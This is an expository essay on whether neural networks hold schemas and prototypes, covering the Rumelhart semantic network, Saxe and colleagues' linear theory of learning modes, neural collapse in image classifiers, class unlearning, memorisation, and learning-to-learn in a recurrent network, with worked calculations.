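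The philosopher Daniel Dennett set a still lower standard in *Real Patterns* (1991), where he argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list, even if the description makes some mistakes. The room schemas meet this standard. Three binary digits are enough to name one of five room types, and the name predicts the state of all 40 descriptors whenever the network starts from a single clue. Dennett took the same view of beliefs. As Stich (1994) explains in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it really is a believer, whatever is inside it. If the common-sense idea of belief involves no claims about what is inside a believer, no discovery about networks can prove it wrong.

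The usual objection is that very different internal workings can produce the same behaviour. Stich mentions a robot that looks up every response in an enormous table, and a body that Martians control from a distance. In a book that Stich reviewed, Clark largely adopted Dennett's view and gave up the idea that beliefs must be straightforward causes. To exclude the robot and the Martian-controlled body, Clark required that a believer be able to recognise its own past mistakes in applying a concept, and sometimes have conscious experiences that involve the concept. Stich replied that his cat surely could not recognise such mistakes, though many members of his family would insist that it had beliefs. He added that philosophers should study what ordinary people think about belief instead of pronouncing on it from an armchair.

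For schemas, the more useful comparison is the table. With 2⁴⁰ entries, one for every set of clamped descriptors, it could reproduce the final states of the rooms network exactly. By Dennett's standard, both would contain the same five patterns. An intervention can distinguish them even though prediction alone can't. Changing one entry in the table changes only one response. The network has only 780 different weights, one for each pair of units, and strengthening the weight between "bed" and "fireplace" can shift the defaults for many different starting points at once.

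### Which causal claim is in danger

Ramsey and colleagues assume the mildest of the three causal claims, that the weights carrying a regularity cause the behaviour. They argue that too many weights take part in every answer for any of them to belong to a single belief.

Shared weights cast doubt on the claim that schemas are separable. When two patterns overlap heavily, as "Dogs have fur" does with its neighbours, changing how a network handles one will usually disturb the other. Schemas are especially prone to this because they consist of what many exemplars share. But the kitchen schema can be removed with little effect on the bedroom schema, and "Fish have eggs" could be added or removed on its own. A researcher therefore has to measure separability for each schema and cannot infer it from shared weights alone.

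The dispute neither refutes nor proves the claim that a network enters a distinct internal state that leads to its answer. In the rooms network, the completed kitchen is a distinct state, and as the network settles, the units already on help determine which others turn on. But every unit in that network is also part of the visible answer. In a network with hidden layers, the state that represents the schema may be a pattern no one has named, and an experimenter would have to find it and then change it to test whether it leads to the answer.

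## A network that learns the categories of plants and animals

In 1990 Rumelhart described a network with hidden layers, where training determines what the patterns of activity represent. Timothy Rogers and James McClelland later used it to model how children acquire general knowledge about the world and how some patients lose that knowledge. A later theory predicts, from the training data alone, which distinctions a simpler version of the network will learn and in what order.

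### From items to their properties

Rumelhart wanted to show that a network could hold the same facts as an explicit tree of concepts. In such a tree, a programmer stores "can grow" once, under "living thing", and every plant and animal below inherits it.

The version in Rogers and McClelland's *Semantic Cognition* (2003) has an input unit for each of eight items: pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon. Four more input units stand for the relations "is a", "is", "can" and "has". The item units feed a hidden layer of eight representation units. These units and the relation units feed a second hidden layer, which feeds 36 attribute units such as "wings" and "fly". Given "canary" and "can", the network should turn on only the attribute units "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing".

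Each item has its own input unit, so the inputs for a pine and an oak are no more alike than those for a pine and a salmon. Any similarity between the items' patterns in the representation layer has to come from learning.

The network learns by backpropagation, in which each hidden unit gets its error signal from the units it feeds, through the weights that connect them. Rogers and McClelland trained the network for 3,500 epochs, or passes through the training set, by which time every output was within 0.1 of its target.

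### Broad groups first

They recorded the representation layer's activity for each item at several points during training. After 50 epochs, the eight patterns were nearly the same. After 100, the plants had separated from the animals, but the finer groups were still wrong. The oak's pattern, for example, was closer to the rose's than to the pine's. By 150 epochs, the trees, flowers, birds and fish had formed four separate groups.

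Infants also seem to learn broad distinctions before finer ones. Rogers and McClelland (2007), in their *Précis of Semantic Cognition*, cite experiments in which infants distinguished animals from furniture at about seven to nine months, but birds from fish only later. Although children learn the word "dog" before "animal", Rogers and McClelland argue that this is because naming starts later, when children already represent both kinds of distinction.

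The order follows from how weight changes add up. At first all the animals have almost the same internal pattern, so a change that helps the network answer that a canary can move also helps with the robin, salmon and sunfish. A change that helps it answer that a canary can fly makes its answers for the two fish worse, so training on the fish reverses that change. Idiosyncrasies cancelled in much the same way in the single-layer dog network.

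Hidden layers add a feedback effect. The error signal reaches the representation layer through the weights that lead forward from it, so almost no error about a distinction reaches that layer until those weights encode the distinction. Once the output "move" starts to depend on the representation layer, errors about "move" push the representations of animals and plants apart. This separation makes the forward weights easier to train, so more of the error reaches the representation layer. The difference between birds and fish starts to grow substantially only after this has happened for animals and plants.

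The network can learn a rarer property before a more common one. It learned that the canary has wings well before it learned that the canary is yellow, although only two of the eight items have wings and three are yellow. Wings go together with feathers and flying, while the yellow items are a bird, a fish and a flower. The network first learns properties that all the items share, such as "grow", but these do not help separate the items because they push all eight patterns in the same direction.

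### Learning in independent modes

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) expresses this explanation in equations. Its network has one hidden layer and no relation inputs, and it is linear, meaning that each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs unchanged. A linear network with no hidden layer could compute the same answers, so the hidden layer changes only the course of learning.

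The equations assume that the weights start small and random, that learning is slow, and that the items appear equally often with inputs that don't overlap. What the network learns then depends only on the table of correlations between inputs and outputs. A standard operation on matrices, the singular value decomposition, splits this table into a sum of modes:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each mode, v is a list with one number for every item, u is a list with one number for every property, and s, the singular value, is the mode's strength. A mode might have positive numbers for the animals and for "move", and negative numbers for the plants and for "roots". Any two modes have item lists with zero overlap and property lists with zero overlap, so each can grow without affecting the others. If a is the strength a mode has reached in the network so far, it grows by

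τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. The factor (s − a) is the remaining error, so learning stops when a reaches s. The factor a is there because the network has two layers of weights. A mode's strength is the product of its strengths in the two layers, and each layer's error signal depends on the strength of the other, so while both are weak neither changes much. This is the feedback effect that Rogers and McClelland described.

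While a is small, the mode grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, so a mode with twice the singular value grows at twice the rate. The full solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s · e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a₀ is the starting strength. A smaller a₀ lengthens the wait before the rise but hardly changes how long the rise takes, so learning looks like a sudden step after a long period of no progress. Without a hidden layer, the equation is τ · db/dt = s − b. Starting from near zero, every mode reaches half its final strength at the same time, 0.69τ, and learning shows no sudden steps.

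### Canary, salmon, oak and rose

Saxe and colleagues' smallest example, which is easy to work through by hand, has four items and seven properties. All four items can grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

The modes depend on how many properties the items share. The canary has three properties. It shares two of them with the salmon, and one each with the oak and the rose. The squared singular values are sums and differences of these counts:

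- for the mode in which all four items have the same sign, 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7
- for the mode that sets animals against plants, 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3
- for the mode that sets the canary against the salmon, 3 − 2 = 1, and the same for the oak against the rose.

The singular values are therefore √7, √3 and 1, or 2.65, 1.73 and 1. With a starting strength of 0.0001, the growth equation gives these times, in units of τ:

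| Mode | Singular value | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all | 2.65 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Animal or plant | 1.73 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Canary or salmon; oak or rose | 1 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.7 |

The network almost finishes learning to separate animals from plants before it makes much progress on telling a canary from a salmon. The times to half strength are in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 2.4, close to the ratio of the inverse singular values, 1 : 1.5 : 2.6.

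Showing some items more often can change the order. Suppose the trainer shows each animal three times as often as each plant, with the same total number of presentations. This multiplies the animals' correlations by 1.5 and the plants' by 0.5, and the singular values become 3.39, 1.50, 1.01 and 0.50. The strongest mode now mainly represents what the animals share. The next is the one that distinguishes the canary from the salmon, ahead of a mode for what the plants share, so the network learns to tell its two animals apart before it learns that plants have roots. The order switches once the animals appear more than twice as often as the plants. (The theory assumes equal frequencies, so these singular values describe growth only while the weights are small. Later on, some of the modes affect one another.)

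### Typicality, prototypes and coherence

A sparrow seems a more typical bird than a penguin. Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality for a distinction as its number in the mode's item list, v, and the prototype as the mode's property list, u. In the trained network, an item's number in v also determines its position along one direction in the hidden layer.

The prototype is the average of all the items' properties, weighted by each item's typicality, and an item's typicality is how closely its properties match the prototype. This circularity was a problem for earlier accounts, because one has to know which items are birds to know which properties matter for birds, and vice versa. The decomposition determines the prototype and the typicalities together, and the network learns both without category labels.

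This prototype differs from the average dog of the earlier memory network because it describes a contrast between two groups rather than the centre of one. For the distinction between animals and plants, its values are +0.58 for "move", −0.58 for "roots", +0.29 for "fly" and "swim", −0.29 for "bark" and "petals", and 0 for "grow". The value for "grow" is 0, even though the average animal grows, because plants grow too.

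Some categories are also more coherent than others. Dogs form a better category than things that are red and can't swim. Saxe and colleagues considered a category hidden in a large, noisy set of items and properties, and defined its coherence as

C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) · K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

The category has K_o members out of N_o items, and K_f characteristic properties out of N_f properties. A member has each characteristic property with probability p, and the background probability is q. In very large data sets, the network doesn't learn the category at all unless C is above 1.

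For example, let p be 0.6 and q be 0.2, which makes the first fraction equal to 1. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 35 items with 35 properties has a coherence of 0.97, and the network learns nothing about it. A category of 40 items with 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26. Saxe and colleagues' formula for accuracy gives a correlation of only 0.4 to 0.5 between the learned category and the true one, so their claim that the network can easily learn a category of this size seems too strong. For 80 items with 80 properties, the correlation is about 0.9.

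For categories within categories, the measure of coherence is the singular value itself, so coherence depends on everything else in the training set. If the canary and the rose both gain one more property, such as being brightly coloured, the finer modes change and group the salmon with the oak, although the salmon's own properties are the same as before.

### Temporary false beliefs

Children sometimes believe things nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones. The theory explains how a network can temporarily make similar mistakes even if every example it sees is correct.

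In the four-item network, the estimate that a salmon can fly is the sum of contributions from the modes. The mode common to all items contributes 0.25 when fully learned, because one item in four flies. The animal–plant mode adds another 0.25, because half of the animals fly. The mode that distinguishes the canary from the salmon contributes −0.5, which brings the total to zero, but the network learns it last. With the times in the table, the estimate climbs to about 0.43 and then falls back to zero, while the network's total error over all facts keeps falling. A network without a hidden layer learns all the modes together, so its estimate doesn't go through this temporary rise.

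The same modes determine how the network generalises new facts to other items. Suppose the trainer teaches it a new property of the canary by adjusting only the weights from the hidden layer to a new output unit. If the network has learned only the mode common to all items, it assigns the property to every item at full strength. Once it has also learned the animal–plant mode, it still assigns the property to the salmon at full strength, but to the oak at a strength of only 0.21. By the end of training, the strengths are 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for the oak. Children's generalisations also tend to narrow as they get older.

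### How far the linear theory reaches

The eight items in Rogers and McClelland's network followed paths very similar to those the equations predict, although its units are nonlinear. Saxe and colleagues show the two sets of paths side by side and compare them by eye. The two networks were trained on different data, so the comparison is better evidence for the order of learning than for the exact timing.

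A linear network also can't do all of the original task. The output for "fly" should be 1 for "canary can" and 0 for "canary is", "oak can" and "oak is". In a linear network, the item and the relation each add a fixed amount to the output. "Can" would have to add 1 more than "is" for the canary but the same as "is" for the oak, which is impossible because the amounts don't change with the item. Saxe and colleagues accept that their model can't perform computations that depend on context.

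*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) draws on this theory for networks that are much larger and far from linear. It attributes the hierarchical arrangement of concepts in language models to which words occur together. The theory also predicts that broad distinctions appear first and in steps, so agreement between word statistics and the arrangement inside a finished model would not be enough to confirm it. Testing that prediction requires measurements at many points during training, like the ones Rogers and McClelland took.

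### A sparrow outside the training set

Rumelhart's demonstration with the network comes close to a causal test. He introduced a new item, a sparrow, with only the information that it is a bird. As Rogers and McClelland describe the procedure, the weights stay fixed while backpropagation adjusts the activity of the representation units, step by step from a neutral pattern, until the output for "bird" gets no closer to its target.

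Rumelhart then used this pattern with the other relations. The network strongly activated the properties that the robin and the canary share, including wings, feathers and flying. It partly activated "red" and "sing", which each belong to only one of the two birds.

This is an intervention on hidden activity, and the outcome is what a bird schema predicts. The search for the pattern used only the output for "bird", so the procedure did not force the network to add wings. The result is good evidence that a state in the representation layer leads to the answers. But the pattern lay close to the patterns for the robin and the canary, the only birds in the training set, so a blend of two remembered birds would explain the result as well as a general schema would. Rogers and McClelland expect that a network trained on more birds would activate the traits of individual birds less.

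### What damage shows

In semantic dementia, tissue in the temporal lobes wastes away and patients gradually lose knowledge of what words and objects mean. Specific knowledge usually goes first. A patient who can no longer name a canary may still call it a bird, and later only an animal. When Rogers and McClelland damaged their trained network, it also lost specific knowledge before general knowledge.

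The distances between the internal patterns suggest why. The canary's pattern is close to the robin's and far from the pine's. A small random disturbance can make the canary's pattern resemble the robin's, so the network loses "sing" but keeps "fly" and "move". Only a large disturbance makes it resemble a plant's. Unusual details should be especially fragile. In *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, Rogers and McClelland (2014) mention the camel's hump and the elephant's floppy ears as properties that distinguish an animal from similar ones.

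Damage doesn't simply reverse the order of learning in the four-item network. If we add an independent random number, with a standard deviation of 0.7, to every weight from the canary's input unit, the network rates "roots" above "move" for the canary 17% of the time, and "swim" above "fly" 16% of the time. The distinction that the network learned first is therefore no more robust than the one it learned last. If each of the two groups has four shared properties instead of one, the error rates are 11% and 16%. General knowledge is more robust in this network when many properties vary together, and learning it early doesn't guarantee robustness. Saxe and colleagues list dementia in damaged networks among the phenomena that require nonlinear processing, though this example suggests that a linear network can reproduce some of it.

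This unselective damage can show that the damaged weights carry the knowledge and which distinctions are fragile, but not that the network has a distinct state for "animal" or stores general knowledge separately. An explicit tree of concepts would lose knowledge in the same order if the damage destroyed its lowest branches first, and so would a memory for separate examples whose details had faded.

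### Removing one mode

A selective intervention would be more informative. In the linear network, each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer. An experimenter could set the activity along the animal–plant direction to zero and leave everything else alone. For the canary, the outputs would change as follows:

| Property | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Grow | 1 | 1 |
| Move | 1 | 0.5 |
| Roots | 0 | 0.5 |
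| Fly | 1 | 0.75 |
| Swim | 0 | −0.25 |
| Bark, petals | 0 | 0.25 |

When the experimenter removes the activity along one direction, the network can no longer determine whether a canary moves or has roots, but it separates "fly" from "swim" by as much as before. The network loses general knowledge while keeping specific knowledge, which is the reverse of semantic dementia. If the experimenter instead reverses the activity along that direction, the canary's output for "move" falls to 0 and its output for "roots" rises to 1.

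The removal should also affect new learning. If the network then learns a new property of the canary, it extends that property to the oak at a strength of 0.57 and to the salmon at only 0.14. Normally, it extends the property more strongly to the salmon, the other animal.

By this calculation, the animal–plant schema in the linear network is causally active and can be separated from the finer distinctions. It cannot be separated from individual facts, because each fact is a sum of several modes. Removing the schema lowers the canary's value for "fly" by a quarter, even though flying is the canary's own property.

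The experimenter would have to remove a direction rather than a unit. Saxe and colleagues trained networks from different small random weights and found that individual units responded quite differently from one network to another, while the similarities between items' patterns were nearly identical. Networks that started with large random weights learned the same answers, but the similarities between items' patterns differed. In such a network the directions for different modes may overlap, so zeroing the activity along one could disturb the others.

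Some modes are not uniquely determined. The canary–salmon and oak–rose modes have the same singular value, so the decomposition could equally well replace them with two mixtures, one of which contrasts the canary and the oak with the salmon and the rose. There is therefore no fact about which pair of schemas the network has learned.

These results come from arithmetic on a linear network. The later layers of the Rumelhart network are nonlinear, so the same intervention might have wider effects there. An experimenter could estimate the animal–plant direction by subtracting the average pattern for the four plants from the average for the four animals, then compare the effects of removing it with those of removing random directions of the same size. If the schema is separable in this network too, the network should still activate "sing" more strongly for the canary than for the robin after the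 animal–plant direction is removed, but confuse "skin" with "roots" for both birds.

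## Class averages inside image classifiers

An image classifier is built much like the Rumelhart network, but with far more units and layers. Its hidden layers convert a picture into a pattern of activity, and its output layer converts that pattern into a score for each class. If training goes on long enough, the patterns in the last hidden layer settle into a regular arrangement around the average of each class. Papyan, Han and Donoho named this neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020).

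They trained 480 networks from three standard families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven labelled image datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet. These range from handwritten digits to photographs in a thousand categories. Every class had the same number of training images, and training continued long after the networks classified almost all of them correctly. The weights keep changing in this late phase because the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, still falls as the network assigns higher probabilities to the correct classes.

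### Four properties

Let h be the activity of the last hidden layer for one image, which researchers call the image's features. Let μ_c be the average of h over the training images of class c, and let m_c be that average minus the average over all classes. The output unit for class c has incoming weights w_c and a bias b_c, so its score is w_c · h + b_c. With C classes, Papyan and colleagues found four trends:

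- The images of a class gather at its average: h → μ_c for every training image of class c.
- The averages spread out symmetrically: the lengths of all the m_c become equal, and the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1).
- The output weights line up with the averages: w_c → α · m_c, with the same α for every class.
- The network in effect chooses the nearest average: the class with the highest w_c · h + b_c becomes the class with the smallest distance |h − μ_c|.

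Two directions have a cosine of 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. For ten classes the predicted cosine is −1/9, or about −0.11, which is an angle of about 96 degrees. This is the widest angle that ten directions can all make with one another. If C arrows of length 1 all have cosine k with one another, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)k. This can't be negative, so k can't be lower than −1/(C − 1).

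Each average is a prototype of the network's internal activity, not of pixels. In a fully collapsed network, every training exemplar produces activity at the last hidden layer that equals its class average, whereas the exemplars in Posner and Keele's experiments stayed scattered around a prototype that none of them matched.

### Why training leads there

Theorists explain collapse with a simplified model that treats the features of each training image as free variables, as if the earlier layers could give any image any features. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review of such explanations, calls this an unconstrained features model. In the model, training minimises the loss plus a penalty on the squared lengths of the features and output weights. The penalty stands in for weight decay, which is commonly used to shrink every weight slightly at each training step. Real weight decay limits the features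 only indirectly, by acting on the weights of the earlier layers. The main properties of collapse then follow from a short argument that leaves out the biases.

If the images of one class have different features, replacing them all with their average doesn't raise the loss. This is because the loss is a convex function of the features, so its value at an average is never higher than the average of its values. The replacement also lowers the penalty, because the squared length of an average is smaller than the average squared length. So at the minimum, all images of a class have the same features, h_c.

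The loss depends only on margins, the amounts by which the right class's score exceeds each of the others. Subtracting the average of the output weights from all of them leaves every margin unchanged and reduces the penalty, so the output weights sum to zero at the minimum. The margins, added up over all pairs of classes, then equal C times the sum of the products w_c · h_c. For a given penalty, this total is largest when each class's features h_c are the same multiple of its output weights w_c, so the features and output weights line up.

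Finally, increasing a margin has diminishing returns, so a fixed total helps most when all margins are equal. The margin of class c over class d is now proportional to |h_c|² − h_c · h_d, and the margin of d over c is proportional to |h_d|² − h_c · h_d. These are equal only if h_c and h_d have the same length. All pairs must then also have the same cosine, and since the features sum to zero, that cosine is −1/(C − 1).

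This argument identifies the lowest point but doesn't prove that gradient descent, the downhill procedure used in training, will reach it. Measurements on real networks suggest that it comes close. Collapse tends to occur when the features reach a characteristic length, and *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) tests whether reaching that length triggers it. The experimenters rescaled the features of a five-layer network trained on MNIST. All nine runs, three in each of three conditions, still collapsed, and the differences of about 30 epochs between conditions were not statistically significant. The experimenters concluded that the loss and weight decay balance at the characteristic length, and that reaching it does not cause collapse. But nine runs of a small network can't exclude a modest effect on timing.

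The simplified model contains no images, so it predicts the same arrangement for labels assigned at random. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites experiments in which networks trained on random labels did collapse. Collapse on the training images is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything that applies to new images.

### What happens to rare classes

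The symmetric arrangement depends on every class having the same number of images. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021), Fang and colleagues analysed a similar model with unbalanced classes. They predicted that the rare classes would be squeezed together, an effect they called minority collapse, and confirmed this in experiments on real networks. Once the averages of two classes merge, the output layer can no longer distinguish those classes.

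A version with squared error, which is simpler than their model, shows why numbers matter. Take a class with n training images whose output should be 1, and ignore interference from other classes. If the output weights have length w and the features have length h in the same direction, the output is z = wh. The cost is

n(1 − z)²/2 + λ(w² + n·h²)/2

where λ is the strength of the penalty. For a given z, the penalty is smallest when w² = n·h², and it then equals λ√n · z. The cost is lowest at z = 1 − λ/√n, or at z = 0 if √n is no greater than λ.

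With λ = 5, a class of 2,500 images reaches an output of 0.9 and a class of 100 reaches 0.5. A class of 25 or fewer stays at zero, so all classes that small have identical features. The benefit of representing a class grows in proportion to its number of images, while the penalty grows only with the square root of that number, and for a very rare class the penalty is larger. The exact threshold depends on the loss and the penalty used.

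### Removing one class

A collapsed network changes its answer from class A to class B if its activity for an image moves more than halfway from the average of A to the average of B. Activity near a class average therefore has a causal effect on the answer, which is unsurprising because it is one step from the output. It is less obvious whether one class can be removed without disturbing the rest.

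Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, removed single classes from trained classifiers. They subtracted the part of every image's features that lay along the direction of the unwanted class's output weights, or of its average features when those weights were unavailable. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, accuracy on the removed class fell from 95.03% to zero, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 94.47% to 94.97%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 92% to zero on the removed class and from 77.69% to 77.65% on the others.

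Most of this result follows from the symmetric arrangement, so the figures are weaker evidence of separability than they appear. Every other class has the same overlap with the removed direction, so the subtraction changes all their scores by the same amount and keeps their order. The removed class always scores zero. If the biases are equal, the remaining scores add up to zero, so at least one is zero or higher, and the removed class can never have the single highest score. Accuracy on the remaining classes can only improve, because images that the network had wrongly assigned to the removed class now go to the class with the next-highest score.

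Deleting the output unit for that class would have given the same answers. The experiment shows that the class can be removed without affecting choices among the other classes, but not that the network has lost its internal representation of the class. Le and colleagues recognised this limit, and also retrained the earlier layers to produce the altered features. This retraining reduced accuracy on the removed CIFAR-10 class to 0.37%, but also lowered accuracy on the other classes to 92.86%.

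Removing a direction did more damage in a network that labels every pixel of a photograph, where some classes cover far more pixels than others. The network's score measures how well its predicted regions overlap the true ones, out of 100. Removing the direction for "dog" lowered the average score on the other classes from 77.81 to 71.53, and removing "cat" lowered it from 77.53 to 70.10. Removing "bicycle" lowered it by only 1.38 points. This may be because dogs and cats share features with other animals and bicycles don't, though the experiment didn't test this.

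Other methods of making a network forget a class often leave the class average in place, though it may no longer produce the answer. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that after unlearning by such methods, the forgotten images remain separable from the rest in the last hidden layer, but the output weights move away from the class averages.

### Does collapse help with new images?

Papyan and colleagues argued that collapse improves performance on new images. They measured each network's test accuracy twice, when it first classified essentially all the training images correctly and again at the end of training. Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and data set, and the median change was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. It fell in the other three, including from 65.04% to 62.38% for DenseNet on ImageNet. Longer training changes much besides collapse, so the gains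 are only weak evidence that collapse caused them.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, pointed out that most of the research had measured collapse only on training images. In their networks, new images stayed scattered even when the training images had gathered tightly. They also argued that new images could not always collapse onto the right averages, because otherwise a network trained on ten pictures would classify perfectly. When they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 images to 50,000, the new images became less scattered and the training images became more scattered. Tighter collapse on the training set therefore went with worse performance, at least when they stopped training.

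Collapse can also discard information that a later task needs. Suppose a network learns to sort ten kinds of picture into two groups of five, animals and objects. If all the pictures in a group end up at the same point, nothing computed from that point can distinguish the five kinds, so accuracy on the ten kinds can't exceed 20%. Hui and colleagues trained a network to sort eight kinds of picture into two groups, saved copies of it at several stages, and retrained each copy to recognise all eight kinds. The more collapsed copies did worse. But those copies had also trained for longer on the first task, which may have made them harder to retrain for other reasons.

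Whether collapse is useful depends on the task. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares two layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The more collapsed layer's features were worse for classifying images from eight other datasets, with an average error of 84.37%, against 57.42% for the less collapsed layer. The more collapsed layer was better at detecting that an image came from an unfamiliar dataset, with an error of 69.49% against 90.59%. The layers also differ in depth, so collapse may not fully explain these results.

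A more direct test is to prevent collapse during training. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that rewarded scatter within classes and small distances between their averages. In three runs from different random starts, the term prevented collapse and moved the angles between the averages far from the symmetric arrangement, but it did not affect accuracy on new images.

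This is good evidence that a network can generalise equally well without tight collapse, but it comes from a narrow range of conditions. The networks reached only about 78% accuracy. When Han and colleagues used a better-suited version of the network and added randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the training images, accuracy rose to 94%, but the same term no longer prevented collapse, and a term ten times as strong made training unstable. So nobody has shown with this method that a network can be highly accurate without collapse. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) uses the same term on the same kind of network and finds that another proposed measure of generalisation works with or without collapse. This supports the original result but does not extend it to more accurate networks.

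The experiment also did not remove the class averages. Even when the images in a class are widely scattered, their average can still determine their scores. For example, scatter at right angles to all the output weights changes no answers. The experiment tests whether images have to lie close to their class average, but not whether the network could work without a common direction for each class.

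Han and colleagues instead attribute good generalisation to a flat loss, one that barely changes when the weights change slightly. When they penalised flatness throughout training on CIFAR-10, accuracy on new images stayed near 60%, but it recovered when they removed the penalty halfway through. They also proved that, under idealised conditions, collapse leads to flatness. If they are right, collapse is only one way for a network to generalise well.

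### Exemplars behind the averages

When all the training images of a class end up at the same point, it may seem that nothing of the individual exemplars remains. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, showed that single images still matter a great deal. They defined how far a network memorises training image i as

P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

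A typical picture of a bee scores near 0, because the network can learn to recognise it from the other bee pictures. An odd or mislabelled picture scores near 1. The influence of a training image on a test image is the same difference, measured on the test image.

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training images, so any given image was missing from the training sets of about 1,200 networks. This avoided training new networks without each image in turn, which would have taken millions of runs. They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet. About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6 points.

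Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which one memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer on one test image by at least 0.15. They found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 pairs included 888 of the 10,000 test images, 774 of which appeared in only one pair. When they retrained the CIFAR-100 networks without the training images in these pairs, accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall.

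Removing an unusual exemplar from training therefore makes the network less accurate mostly on the few new images that resemble it. The strongest pairs were often near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which exaggerates how useful memorisation would be in collections without such pairs. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were different pictures that looked alike.

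Feldman had earlier proposed that networks memorise because many classes contain rare subtypes with only one or two training images. A learner can't tell a useful rare image from a mislabelled one, so it has to memorise both to do well. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later studies of language tasks support this account. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorising rare examples may help a network handle new combinations of them.

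*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test that suppresses memorisation while keeping all the training images. The experimenters penalised memorisation while training a network on a version of ImageNet with many rare classes. The network then failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while results for larger classes sometimes improved. This fits Feldman's account, although a penalty this strong may also have hindered other kinds of learning in the small classes.

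Feldman and Zhang also investigated where the memorised information is stored. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its hidden layers fixed, and trained 4,000 new output layers on random subsets of the images. Only 38 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network each time. The fixed hidden layers already placed the unusual images close to the rest of their class, so a new output layer could classify them correctly without having trained on them. Feldman and Zhang did not measure collapse, but their result shows how it can coexist with memory for exemplars. The earlier layers retain information from an odd picture of a bee and use it to map that picture, and new ones like it, to the same place as the other bees.

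## A network that learns new problems faster by reusing a task schema

An image classifier's class averages cover a fixed list of classes, but a schema can also describe a kind of problem, which may help a learner solve new problems of that kind. The psychologist Harry Harlow gave the classic demonstration in 1949. He gave macaque monkeys a long series of problems, each with two new stimuli, only one of which led to a reward. Over a few hundred problems, the monkeys improved until they could learn a new one in a single trial. One trial is enough for a learner that knows to repeat the first choice if it was rewarded and switch if it wasn't. Harlow concluded that the monkeys had formed a "learning set", an abstract grasp of this kind of problem, and were learning to learn.

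Goudar, Peysakhovich and colleagues found a similar improvement in a neural network (*Schema formation in a neural population subspace underlies learning-to-learn*, 2023). They traced it to a pattern of activity that the problems share, then tested whether reusing that pattern makes the network learn faster.

### A thousand problems in a row

The network has 11 input units, 100 recurrent units and three output units. The recurrent units send activity to one another, so each moment's activity affects the next. One input signals that the network should keep fixating, as a monkey would keep its eyes on the centre of a screen, and the other ten describe a stimulus. The outputs stand for fixation, response 1 and response 2.

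Each simulated trial lasts two seconds. The stimulus appears for half a second and disappears, and the network must keep fixating for another second. Then the fixation signal turns off and the network has half a second to respond. Each problem consists of two new random stimuli, each paired with one of the two responses. The timing and the responses stay the same across problems.

Goudar and colleagues trained the network on each problem by backpropagation, changing the weights after every trial, until its average error over 50 consecutive trials fell below a set limit. They then started the next problem without resetting the weights. The training objective did not reward fast learning, whereas meta-learning methods search explicitly for weights from which a network will learn quickly.

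The network needed a few thousand trials to learn the first problem and a few hundred to learn the second. The number kept falling over the next few hundred problems and levelled off at about 20, close to the 15 to 20 that well-trained macaques need on similar problems. In 30 networks with different starting weights, the decline followed an exponential curve with an average time constant of 47.5 problems, so the excess over the final level halved about every 33 problems.

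The drop after the first problem exaggerates how much the network learned about this kind of problem. The network started with random weights, so it also had to learn to fixate and respond during the first problem, which is why Goudar and colleagues left that problem out of the curve. The network's final performance is also well short of that of Harlow's monkeys. The two stimuli always have different responses, so a learner that fully used this fact could work out both responses from one trial. The network changes its weights only slightly after each trial, which probably prevents it from learning that fast.

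### What the problems have in common

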